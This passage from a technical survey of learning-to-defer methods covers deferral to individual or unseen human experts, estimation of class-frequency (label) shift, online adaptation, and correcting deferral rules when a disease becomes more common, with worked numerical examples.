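The covariance can determine whether the system should defer. Suppose $H$ and $Y$ both have a variance of 4. If the system issues its own best estimate, its expected error is 4. An expert who is right on average but whose forecasts are unrelated to the outcome has an expected error of 8. An expert whose forecasts are one degree too high on average but have a covariance of 3.5 with the outcome has an expected error of 1 + 4 + 4 − 7 = 2, so deferring to this expert is worth a small fee.

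### Regret without exploration

Montreuil and colleagues prove that the regret of L2D-SLDS can grow as slowly as $\sqrt T$ without any deliberate exploration. They measure regret against a policy that may change its choice on every case, which is a much stricter standard than the best fixed policy. However, this comparison policy has no hindsight and uses the true probabilities given only what the system has observed. If an expert improves unpredictably while the system is not consulting them, the comparison policy has no record of the improvement either, so the missed opportunity adds nothing to the regret. Regret defined this way therefore omits much of the benefit of exploration.

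The proof covers two situations, both with demanding conditions. In one, the system starts with several candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and the outcomes reveal whatever makes one option better than another. A demand surge that hurts some forecasters more than others could meet this last condition, but a private improvement in one expert would not, because the outcomes don't reflect it.

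In the other situation, the archive contains enough evidence to rule out the inaccurate candidates before deployment, and the number of past dates needed grows only with $\log T$. But the remaining candidates must have an error of at most a constant divided by $T$ on every date (measured by the chi-squared divergence, a statistical distance). A stream ten times as long therefore allows only a tenth of the error. The parameters learned from the archive stay fixed after deployment, so neither result is likely to cover a kind of change that never occurred in the archive.

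Montreuil and colleagues compared L2D-SLDS with eight bandit methods that had the same archive and feedback. They used datasets from Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, each with four simple statistical models as the experts. L2D-SLDS had the lowest average cost on all three, by 9.6% on Jena, 1.7% on Melbourne and 1.2% on Delhi. On Jena and Melbourne consultation was free and the system always consulted, so it only had to choose among experts. On Delhi it consulted in eight of 472 rounds. A separate test on Jena varied the consultation fee. As the fee rose, the share of rounds in which the system consulted fell from 100% to 61% and finally to zero. L2D-SLDS had the lowest cost at every fee except the highest, where it tied with the best alternatives.

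Exploration did not help in these tests. On Jena, adding one exploration rule to the same model raised the cost by 11%, and adding another raised it by 23%. Discounting old data was the worst of the bandit methods on Delhi, although it had been the best alternative there in the tests of learned corrections. Its value seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Remembering absent experts instead of resetting them lowered the cost on Jena by only 0.3%. Again, the comparisons did not include a frozen policy.

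It is unclear how much of this would carry over to people. Two radiologists who both struggle with images from a new scanner would fit the model well, but one radiologist's bad night doesn't help predict a colleague's performance. The archive would also be hard to build, because few organizations have several people answer the same cases for long enough to estimate how their errors correlate.

### Experts the system has never seen

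A hospital may bring in a radiologist from elsewhere for a single week. Treating the newcomer as an average expert, as CoDoC did, works badly if experts differ a lot. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a deferral rule that also takes a small sample of the expert's past answers, called the context set. Each item consists of a case, its true label and the expert's answer.

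A network $\gamma$ turns each item into a vector, and the average of the $B$ vectors represents the expert:

$$\psi_e=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(x_b,y_b,m_b)$$

The deferral score depends on both $\psi_e$ and the current case. The system learns to use $\psi_e$ by training on many experts, which is called meta-learning. For a new expert, it only has to compute the average, without further training. A refined version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current one, so a doctor who is mediocre overall can still receive the few kinds of case they handle well. Another version starts from the average expert and briefly retrains (fine-tunes) the network on the new expert's answers.

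Tailor and colleagues used context sets of 50 past answers per expert for everyday photographs and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. They trained on ten simulated experts and tested on five of these and five new ones. Each expert was always right on one class, or five for traffic signs, and had a fixed chance of knowing the answer on the others. The context sets improved accuracy, but by less as the experts became more alike. Averaging the vectors worked better than fine-tuning.

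Such experts are easy to tell apart. With ten classes, 50 answers provide about five per class. An expert who mostly guesses and is right 19% of the time on a class has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting all five right. Real experts may differ by much less. An expert who is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting all five right, and one who is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance, so five answers hardly distinguish them.

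Without a context set, the system kept nearly 99% of cases for the model. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but a newcomer would then receive hardly any cases from which to build a record. They suggest having the new doctor diagnose some historical cases as a warm-up before the first shift. Unlike deferred cases, these can be a representative sample. The method assumes that newcomers resemble the experts used in training, and they leave experts who change after training to future work.

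### Fewer answers for training

The method needs few answers from a newcomer but many from the experts it trains on. If ten experts each label 45,000 images, that is 450,000 answers. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) reduce the number per expert to 100 or fewer. They train a model to predict, from a few of an expert's answers, whether the expert would label another image correctly. When the model is at least 95% confident about an unlabeled image, it uses its prediction as a label and learns to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy of the image. It then fills in the missing answers for every expert, and the deferral system trains on those.

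The results below show system accuracy in percent, with 50 answers from each expert at test time. Half of the test experts were new. The context-set column reports the version that weights all past answers equally.

| Data | Answers per expert in training | Model alone | Average expert | Fine-tuning | Context set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 100 | 76.3 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 |
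| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 100 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| German traffic signs | 86 | 74.8 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |

Using fifty answers gave a gain of 1.4 to 3.3 points over treating everyone as average, while fine-tuning on the same answers gave a gain of 0 to 1.4 points. These results came close to those of a system trained on every expert's true answers.

The simulated experts on the photographs and clothing were perfect on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two. Ramgolam and colleagues also tried weaker experts on the photographs. With experts who knew only five classes, the average-expert system was 3.8 points less accurate than the model alone, while the system with a context set was 4.4 points more accurate. With experts who knew only two, both systems did worse than the model, by 11.8 points for the average-expert system and 0.9 points for the one with a context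 set. Knowing the individual expert seems to help most by preventing bad deferrals. But a system that is free to keep every case should never do worse than its own model, so the learned rules were still far from optimal.

The savings depend on experts being more consistent than real people usually are. Ramgolam and colleagues found that the method needs a clean initial set, in which the expert is always right or always wrong on a given type of input, and that noise in this set does disproportionate harm.

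### Fine-tuning to one person

Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, tested their method on both simulated experts and real annotators. They trained a model on many people's answers to predict when a human is right, then fine-tuned it on one person's answers and used the result to fit the classifier and deferral rule for that person. Simulated experts provided 250 answers each. Eleven annotators from CIFAR-10H provided 100 each, and the researchers kept another 100 for testing.

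For simulated experts, fine-tuning improved predictions of when the expert would be right, especially for experts who knew few classes, but it did not consistently improve the accuracy of the whole system. For real annotators, even the predictions did not consistently improve. When they did, system accuracy also rose in 75% of cases. One likely reason for the weak results is that CIFAR-10H workers make few mistakes. At an average accuracy of 95%, 100 answers contain only about five errors from which to learn where a person is weak.

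Raman and Yee also simulated a car that can drive itself or hand over to its owner, whose speed depends on rain and darkness. Fine-tuning on 128 trips by one driver shortened the average trip by 30 seconds. Perfect knowledge of the driver's average times would have saved two and a half minutes, so fine-tuning recovered about 20% of the possible gain, with perfect knowledge rather than a refit as the benchmark. The medians with and without fine-tuning were close, and the averages differed mainly because a few drivers had very long average trips without it.

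### Learning about a person from scratch

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, addresses a related problem in which the human always makes the decision and the system chooses what help to show. Their tool, Modiste, starts with no answers from the person. On photographs, the options are no help, a model's prediction, or the distribution of answers from several other people. On exam questions, they are no help or a language model's answer. Modiste estimates how often the person would be wrong with each kind of help on cases like the current one. It shows the kind with the lowest estimated error, after an adjustment that favors options it has rarely tried, and updates the estimates when it learns whether the person was right.

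Pilot studies suggested that people could reasonably get through at most 100 photographs or 60 questions in one session of 20 to 40 minutes. In simulations, Modiste did as well as the best single kind of help when personalization offered no benefit. Bhatt and colleagues report that their later experiments with 80 people broadly supported the simulations, and that personalized policies were useful when people benefited from access to the help.

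With so few answers, Modiste can learn only large differences. The exam questions covered four topics, so two options give eight combinations, with about seven or eight answers each. For someone who is right 70% of the time, an accuracy estimate from that many answers has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The photographs suited the method because the researchers had deliberately spoiled some classes for the model and others for the human consensus, so the right kind of help differed sharply between classes.

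The participants also changed during the session. After each answer, Modiste showed them whether their answer and the help had each been right, so that they could learn when to rely on the help. Its estimates give early answers as much weight as later ones, so mistakes a person made with one kind of help still count against it, even if the person has since learned to avoid them.

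## Estimating new class frequencies from unlabeled cases

The methods so far learn from outcomes or experts' answers, which may arrive late or only for some cases. If only the class frequencies have changed, an operator can estimate the new ones from the model's outputs on unlabeled cases. The model can score every case, including those the system defers, and the operator needs to store all the scores because the cases the system keeps are not a representative sample.

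### When the label-shift assumption holds

Write $p$ for probabilities in the labeled data from before deployment and $q$ for probabilities among the new cases. Label shift means that

$$q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)\quad\text{for every input } x \text{ and class } y,$$

while the class frequencies $q(y)$ may differ from $p(y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, add two conditions for estimating $q(y)$. Every class among the new cases must also occur in the labeled data, and the model's answers must distinguish the classes well enough for the calculation below.

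The assumption is most plausible when the class causes the input, as when pneumonia causes shadows on a chest X-ray. During an outbreak, more patients have these shadows, but the shadows look the same as before. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell butterflies from beetles in a forest and then used in a meadow. Butterflies are more common in the meadow, but they look much the same.

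The label shift assumption is less plausible when the input causes the class. If incomes fall, more borrowers default, but the typical defaulter's income probably changes too. Lipton and colleagues point out that it also fails when an unobserved factor affects both the class and the input. The time between screenings could be such a factor. The American women in the CoDoC test had mammograms more often than the British women, so their cancers had less time to grow and were probably smaller when the radiologists saw them. Broad classes can cause a similar problem. If "diseased" includes mild and severe cases and only the mild ones become more common, the typical diseased image changes.

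### Correcting the count of flagged cases

Suppose 10% of patients in the labeled data had a disease, and the model flagged 80% of those patients and 10% of the healthy ones. It therefore flagged 17% of all patients in that data, but it now flags 31%.

The flagged share is a poor estimate of how common the disease is, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Averaging the model's probabilities doesn't work either, because they still reflect the old frequency. If they were calibrated on the old data, they are 47% for a flagged patient and 2.4% for any other, so their average over the new patients is only 16%. Ziegler and Czyż prove that with two classes and an imperfect model, this average moves toward the new frequency but never reaches it.

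Lipton and colleagues instead work backwards from the model's known error rates, a method they call black-box shift estimation. Under label shift the model behaves as before within each class, so its sensitivity $s$ is still 0.80 and its false-positive rate $u$ is still 0.10. If $\pi$ is the new frequency of the disease, the flagged share $f$ must satisfy

$$f=s\,\pi+u\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{f-u}{s-u}.$$

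The estimate is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%, so the disease has become three times as common.

With more than two classes, the same argument gives a system of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of labeled cases that belong to class $j$ and receive answer $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of new cases that receive answer $i$. The ratios of new to old frequencies, $w_j=q(j)/p(j)$, then satisfy

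$$\mu=C\,w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu.$$

The model can be inaccurate and badly calibrated, as long as its confusion matrix $C$ has an inverse. $C$ has no inverse if, for example, the model gives the same mix of answers for two classes.

With two classes and $m$ new cases, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{s-u}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}.$$

For 1,000 new patients in the example, this is 2.1 percentage points. If the model flagged 50% of diseased patients and 40% of healthy ones, it would be 16 points, making the estimate nearly useless. The variance grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates. For several classes, Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that grows with the inverse square of the smallest singular value of $C$, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. Their algorithm leaves the model uncorrected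 when this value is below a set limit.

Estimating the two rates from labeled data adds further error. If the rates come from 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients, the standard error in the example rises to 2.9 points, and it would still be 2.0 points with an unlimited number of new patients. The frequency of a rare disease is even harder to estimate. If 1% of patients have the disease, the standard error from 1,000 new patients is 1.4 points even when the rates are known exactly, and reducing it to half a point takes about 7,800 patients. The estimate can also be negative, as when a flagged share of 8% implies a frequency of −3%. Lipton and colleagues set the weight to zero in such cases.

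Correcting for a shift that has not happened only adds noise, so they suggest testing for one first. Under their assumptions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's answers has changed, which an ordinary two-sample test can detect. In the example, the new flagged share of 31% is about 12 standard errors above the old share of 17%.

Ziegler and Czyż found that direct inversion is of limited use when the classifier is not very accurate. They sort the model's predictions into bins and look for the class frequencies that make the observed bin counts most likely.

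### Using the probabilities themselves

Counting flagged cases treats a patient with a probability of 0.95 like one with 0.55. The expectation-maximization method (EM), which Saerens and colleagues proposed for this problem in 2002, uses the full probabilities. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe it as a repeated pair of steps. Starting from the old frequencies, the method rescales the probabilities of each new case $x_k$ to the current estimate $\hat q$:

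$$\hat q(i\mid x_k)=\frac{\frac{\hat q(i)}{p(i)}\,p(i\mid x_k)}{\sum_j \frac{\hat q(j)}{p(j)}\,p(j\mid x_k)}$$

This rescaling is called prior correction. The average of the rescaled probabilities over all new cases then becomes the next estimate. The table shows two iterations for five patients, with an old disease frequency of 20%.

| Patient | Probability in iteration 1 | Probability in iteration 2 |
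|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| New estimate (average) | 0.31 | 0.39 |

In iteration 1 the estimate equals the old frequency, so the probabilities don't change and the new estimate is their average, 0.31. In iteration 2 the method multiplies each probability of disease by 0.31/0.20 = 1.55 and each probability of health by 0.69/0.80 = 0.86, then rescales each patient's two probabilities to sum to one. Patient B's probability of disease rises from 0.50 to 0.64. With further iterations the estimate settles at 52%, but five patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

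What the method maximizes is the likelihood of the new inputs,

$$\sum_k\log\sum_i \frac{p(i\mid x_k)}{p(i)}\,q(i),$$

up to a constant. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p(i\mid x_k)/p(i)$ is proportional to the probability of seeing input $x_k$ in class $i$, so the method needs no separate model of what images of each class look like. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this function is concave, which means that EM cannot get stuck at an inferior local maximum.

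The ratios are correct only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the model from the earlier example is overconfident and gives flagged patients a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.47, and the others 0.01 instead of 0.024. Even if nothing has changed and the model still flags 17% of patients, EM raises the estimated frequency from 10% to 18%. Alexandari and colleagues suggest replacing the old frequency in the formula with the model's average prediction on labeled data, which here is 16%. EM then correctly finds no change, but if the disease becomes three times as common, it estimates only a 1.9-fold increase.

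Recalibrating the model on held-out labeled data works better, but the type of calibration matters. Temperature scaling, the most popular type, divides all of a network's scores by one constant. This corrects general overconfidence, but the average prediction for a class can remain too high or too low. Bias-corrected temperature scaling also adds a separate constant for each class.

Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with confusion-matrix estimation and regularized estimation. Regularized estimation, developed by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, is a variant of confusion-matrix estimation that penalizes large estimated changes to reduce noise. In one test on retinal photographs, the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. The table gives each method's median squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old frequencies, with 1,500 labeled images.

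| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | With class constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Regularized | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| EM | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.010 |

EM went from worst to best, and temperature scaling alone hardly helped it. When the healthy share instead fell to 50%, rescaling with the EM estimate raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points after calibration with class constants and by 2.2 points without calibration. Class constants are not sufficient on their own either. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026), which also corrects for label shift, reports that adjusting only for class bias was not enough because the probabilities were miscalibrated even without a shift.

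### A single pass through the cases

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces the repeated averaging with LEIP, a method that counts labels one case at a time.

1. It takes the cases on which the model is most confident and counts their predicted labels. If the model's lowest recall for any class was 80% on labeled data, this group is the most confident 80% of cases.
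2. It sorts the remaining cases from most to least confident.
3. It rescales the probabilities of the next case to the class frequencies in the current count, then adds the most probable label to the count.
4. After the last case, it rescales every case once more using the final count. The resulting labels give the estimate.

LEIP only needs the most probable label to be right after rescaling, which is weaker than requiring full calibration. Zhang and colleagues tested it on photographs from CIFAR-10 with randomly altered class frequencies. In one typical setting, with 2,500 labeled images and class constants in the calibration, the mean squared error in the frequency ratios was 0.0006 for LEIP, 0.0012 for EM and 0.0015 for regularized estimation. Since the ten classes were originally about equally common, the typical error in a class's frequency was roughly 0.24, 0.35 and 0.38 percentage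 points, respectively.

LEIP's advantage also depends on calibration. With uncalibrated probabilities and the strongest shift, regularized estimation had less than half LEIP's squared error in the same test. On handwritten digits with temperature scaling, LEIP did worse than EM in all nine settings. More accurate frequency estimates did little to improve classification. Under the strongest shift, rescaling the classifier raised accuracy slightly but lowered average recall over the classes considerably. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed.

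Counting labels works poorly for screening. In the earlier example, even a flagged patient has only a 47% probability of disease, so the most probable label is always "healthy". LEIP would at first count no diseased patients, although 30% of the patients have the disease, and rescaling to a frequency of zero would keep the count at zero. Zhang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming a reasonably accurate classifier, and they leave streams to future work.

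### Estimating the loss without labels

When cases arrive in a stream, the frequencies may change again before the operator has collected a large batch. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, therefore estimate the frequencies from each case. Applying the formula for $\pi$ to one patient gives (1 − 0.10)/0.70 = 1.29 if the model flags the patient and (0 − 0.10)/0.70 = −0.14 if it doesn't. Neither number is a possible frequency, but when the model flags 31% of patients, the estimates average 0.30.

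The operator can estimate the model's error rate in the same way, without new labels. Under label shift the model still misses 20% of diseased patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, so its overall error rate is $0.20\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi)$, which has risen from 11% to 13%. The operator can also use the labeled data to measure the error rates within each class for any rescaled version of the model, and then compare rescalings on the current stream.

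Wu and colleagues use these estimates in two algorithms. Follow The History rescales the model to the average of all frequency estimates since deployment. Online gradient descent adjusts the rescaling slightly after each case to reduce the estimated loss. For both, they prove that the average regret per case, relative to the best fixed rescaling in hindsight, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ cases (up to logarithmic factors for Follow The History). The proof for gradient descent assumes that the loss is a convex function of the rescaling weights, and the proof for Follow The History assumes that the original model is close to optimal. Bai, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) that the convexity assumption can hardly hold, because the classifier always picks the class with the highest score and its loss therefore changes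 in jumps.

### How long a window to use

A simple way to follow moving frequencies is to average only the latest $w$ estimates. Lipton and colleagues had already noted the trade-off: a long window reduces sampling error but includes older cases. If the frequency changes steadily by $d$ per case, the average lags behind by about $dw/2$, so the mean squared error is roughly

$$\frac{v}{w}+\left(\frac{dw}{2}\right)^2,\qquad v=\frac{f(1-f)}{(s-u)^2},$$

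which is smallest at $w=(2v/d^2)^{1/3}$.

If the frequency of the disease in the example rises steadily from 10% to 30% over 10,000 patients, the best window near the end is about 1,300 patients. The estimate then has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and lags the true frequency by 1.3 points. With a window of 100 patients, the standard error would be 6.6 points, and with a window of 10,000, the lag would be 10 points. If the change were ten times slower, the best window would be nearly five times as long. As with the expiry of old reviews, the operator has to choose the window without knowing how fast the frequency is changing.

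Wu and colleagues tested fixed windows on a simulated stream of 100,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats. They also used a real stream of 58,437 computer science papers from arXiv, sorted by submission date, where the task was to predict each paper's category. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Method | Period of 100 | Period of 1,000 | Period of 10,000 | Papers |
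|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 | 27.21 |
| Best fixed rescaling in hindsight | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 | 25.56 |
| Follow The History | 10.27 | 10.25 | 10.33 | 25.62 |
| Window of 100 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 | 30.14 |
| Window of 1,000 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 | 26.09 |
| Window of 10,000 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 | 25.87 |
| Gradient descent | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 | 25.70 |

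A window much shorter than the period worked very well on the simulated stream. But each window did worst when its length matched the period, because it still contained mostly dogs when cats became common and only caught up as the phase ended. Seasonal diseases could cause the same problem. On the papers, the window of 100 did worse than no adaptation, probably because 100 papers across 23 categories is only about four per category. With the best fixed rescaling in place of a refit, the recovered share on the papers was 96% for Follow The History and −178% for the window of 100. Wu and colleagues recommend gradient descent, which was never much worse than the best fixed rescaling.

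### Following frequencies at an unknown speed

Instead of the best fixed rescaling, Bai and colleagues compare the system with the best model for each moment, a measure called dynamic regret. Their bound depends on the total drift $V_T$, the sum of all changes in all class frequencies over the stream:

$$\text{dynamic regret}=O\big(V_T^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big)$$

These powers follow from the window calculation. With the best window, the typical error in the estimated frequency is proportional to $d^{1/3}$. If the total drift is spread evenly, $d$ is about $V_T/T$, so the total error over $T$ cases is proportional to $T\,(V_T/T)^{1/3}=V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

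Each switch between the dog and cat phases adds 1 to $V_T$. If the hidden constant is 1, ten switches in 100,000 cases give a bound of about 4,600, or 4.6% of cases. With 1,000 switches, the bound rises to 22%, well above the 12% error rate of the model without adaptation. The guarantee is therefore useful only when changes are fairly slow or infrequent.

ATLAS, an algorithm by Bai and colleagues, achieves this rate without knowing the drift in advance. It retrains the model itself on labeled data from before deployment, weighted by the estimated new frequencies. Several copies of the model learn at different speeds, and the system gives more weight to those with a lower estimated loss. On synthetic data whose frequencies switched back and forth, the error rate was 7.9% without adaptation, 6.5% with Follow The History and 4.3% with ATLAS. A variant of ATLAS that used frequencies from earlier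 cycles as a hint reduced the error rate to 3.4%. When the frequencies drifted steadily in one direction, the error rate was 4.7% with Follow The History and 5.4% with ATLAS.

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, leave the model unchanged and track the class frequencies as a separate regression problem. Their preferred method, FLH-FTL, combines running averages that start at different times and gives more weight to those that have recently predicted well. In effect, the averaging window grows while the frequencies are stable and shrinks after a jump. They prove the same rate as Bai and colleagues without assuming convexity, so the method works with models such as random forests. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

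The proof treats the confusion matrix as known. Baby and colleagues justify this by limiting the number of rounds to the order of the square root of the number of labeled cases. With a constant factor of 1, a stream of 1,000 rounds would need a million labeled cases. They regard this as a simplification, and their experiments used far fewer labeled cases.

Those experiments had 1,000 rounds with ten new cases in each. The table gives percentage error rates when class frequencies jumped at random times. The recovered share is calculated using a model rescaled to the true current frequencies instead of the refit.

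| Data | No adaptation | Follow The History | FLH-FTL | True frequencies | Recovered share of FLH-FTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 65% |
| MNIST digits | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 | 11 | 10 | 5.4 | 57% |
| EuroSAT satellite images | 13 | 10 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 15 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 65% |
| arXiv papers | 23 | 20 | 19 | 7.7 | 26% |

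FLH-FTL had the lowest error among the practical methods on all six datasets, but its lead over Follow The History was only 0.1 to 1.1 points. When the frequencies rose and fell in a smooth wave, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points. The recovered shares are lower than on Wu and colleagues' stream of papers, partly because the standard is much stricter.

ATLAS did no better than Follow The History on any of these datasets when the class frequencies changed abruptly. One likely reason is that ATLAS needs held-out labeled data to retrain the model, and Baby and colleagues deliberately held out less than earlier papers did. ATLAS also received only ten new cases per round, compared with 100 in the test by Bai and colleagues. Rescaling a fixed model therefore seems safer when labeled data are scarce, and it is the only option for a system like CoDoC, whose users cannot alter the diagnostic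 model.

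## Resetting the deferral rule when class frequencies change

Once an operator has estimated the new class frequencies, correcting the model's probabilities takes only simple arithmetic. But label shift also changes the expert's chance of being right, as explained earlier, so the operator has to correct the deferral rule's estimate of that chance too.

### Correcting both sides of the comparison

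Prior correction takes a simple form with two classes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the ratio of the class frequencies times a ratio of likelihoods that label shift leaves unchanged. If the positive class goes from a share $\pi$ of cases to a share $\pi'$, the operator therefore multiplies the odds of every case by the same number:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

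Suppose a disease goes from 10% to 30% of cases, which multiplies the odds of disease by 3.86. For a case that the model scored at 5%, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.203, which is a probability of 16.9%. The model's best answer is still "healthy", but the chance that this answer is right has fallen from 95% to 83.1%.

The expert's chance of being right is an average of the expert's accuracy on each class, weighted by the probability of that class:

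$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)=\sum_k q(k\mid x)\,a_k(x),\qquad a_k(x)=\Pr(m=k\mid y=k,x)$$

If the expert has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92, the expert's chance of being correct on this case was 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 91.4% before the change and is 90.0% after it. The model was previously better by 3.6 percentage points, but the expert is now better by 6.9, so the system should defer the case unless the penalty for deferring exceeds 0.069 errors.

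If the expert is equally sensitive and specific on all cases, and deferring costs nothing, it is worth deferring whenever the probability of disease lies between

$$\frac{1-a_0}{a_1+1-a_0}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a_0}{a_0+1-a_1},$$

where $a_1$ is the sensitivity and $a_0$ the specificity. For this expert the limits are 9.1% and 82.1%. They do not depend on the class frequencies, so they stay the same as long as the system applies them to corrected probabilities. On the model's original scores, the range for deferral moves to between 2.5% and 54.4%. An operator can correct the probabilities or move the cut-offs, but doing both would correct for the same change twice.

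The table applies this to a stream with four kinds of case.

| Original probability | Corrected probability | Share of cases before | Share after | Model right after | Expert right after | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8% | 60% | 48.0% | 96.3% | 91.6% | Never |
| 5% | 16.9% | 25% | 22.2% | 83.1% | 90.0% | Only after |
| 40% | 72.0% | 10% | 16.7% | 72.0% | 83.4% | Before and after |
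| 83% | 95.0% | 5% | 13.1% | 95.0% | 80.6% | Never |

After the change, a frozen policy would have an overall error rate of 9.0%, compared with 7.5% for the corrected policy. The corrected policy defers 38.9% of cases, up from 10% before the change.

### Why one overall accuracy is not enough

The deferral output of Mozannar and Sontag's network gives only the overall probability that the expert is right. An operator cannot correct it for new class frequencies, because experts with very different accuracies on each class can have the same overall accuracy on a case.

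For the case scored at 5%, an overall accuracy of 91.4% could belong to any of these experts:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.909 | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.920 | 91.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.936 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.00 | 0.962 | 91.4% | 80.0% |

The model is now right 83.1% of the time, so the overall accuracy is not enough to tell whether the expert is better. In the example, correcting only the model's accuracy and leaving the expert's at 91.4% would make deferring appear to raise accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, when it raises it by 6.9.

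Developers who still have the original tuning data can estimate the expert's accuracy separately for each class, or train a model to predict the expert's answer from the input and the true label. Both methods need enough cases of every class. With 100 diseased cases, an estimated sensitivity of 0.80 has a standard error of 4 points. This adds only 0.7 points of error to the expert's estimated accuracy on the case with a 16.9% probability of disease, but 2.9 points on the case with a 72% probability.

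### How people respond when a class becomes more or less common

The correction assumes that the expert's sensitivity and specificity do not change with the class frequencies. This is doubtful, because people in visual search experiments tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a working breast screening service. They added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the share of cancers was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate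 was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance.

This pattern suggests that radiologists change their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before calling a case positive. However, the experiment changed the setting as well as the frequency, and a false alarm in the laboratory had no consequences for a patient. The fifty-fold difference in frequency is also far larger than most operators will face.

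Feedback seems to strongly affect how people respond when class frequencies change. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify abnormal white blood cells, whose share of the images fell from 50% to 20%. When participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, the professionals less so. Without feedback, there was little or no such effect. Twelve novices did the task with feedback and then repeated it without. They remained just as reluctant to call a cell abnormal, even though half of the cells were abnormal again. Lyu and colleagues also cite experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite and widened their definition of a category as it became rarer.

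Suppose the expert in the example responds to the more common disease by changing criterion, becoming more sensitive (0.88) and less specific (0.88). The expert's accuracy is then 88.0% on both the 16.9% case and the 72% case, whereas the predicted values were 90.0% and 83.4%. The standard correction would therefore overstate the benefit of deferring cases that are probably healthy and understate it for cases that are probably diseased. In a screening service, outcomes arrive slowly and readers may keep their old criterion for a while, so the correction could work at first and then become less accurate.

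The deferral rule also changes how often experts see each class. If the model keeps two thirds of all cases and nearly all of these are healthy, disease is about three times as common among the cases that reach the expert as among all cases. Any change in coverage changes this frequency.

Attempts to control the effect have had limited success. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task. In one experiment participants found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled, which would be too many in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most of the remedies its researchers tried in the laboratory did not work, although a burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help. It is probably more practical for an operator to remeasure the expert's sensitivity and specificity on recent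 deferred cases with known outcomes.

### When the cut-offs have to move as well

Corrected probabilities are enough when each error and each deferral has a fixed penalty, because the system can then decide each case separately, but not when the goal depends on the whole set of decisions.

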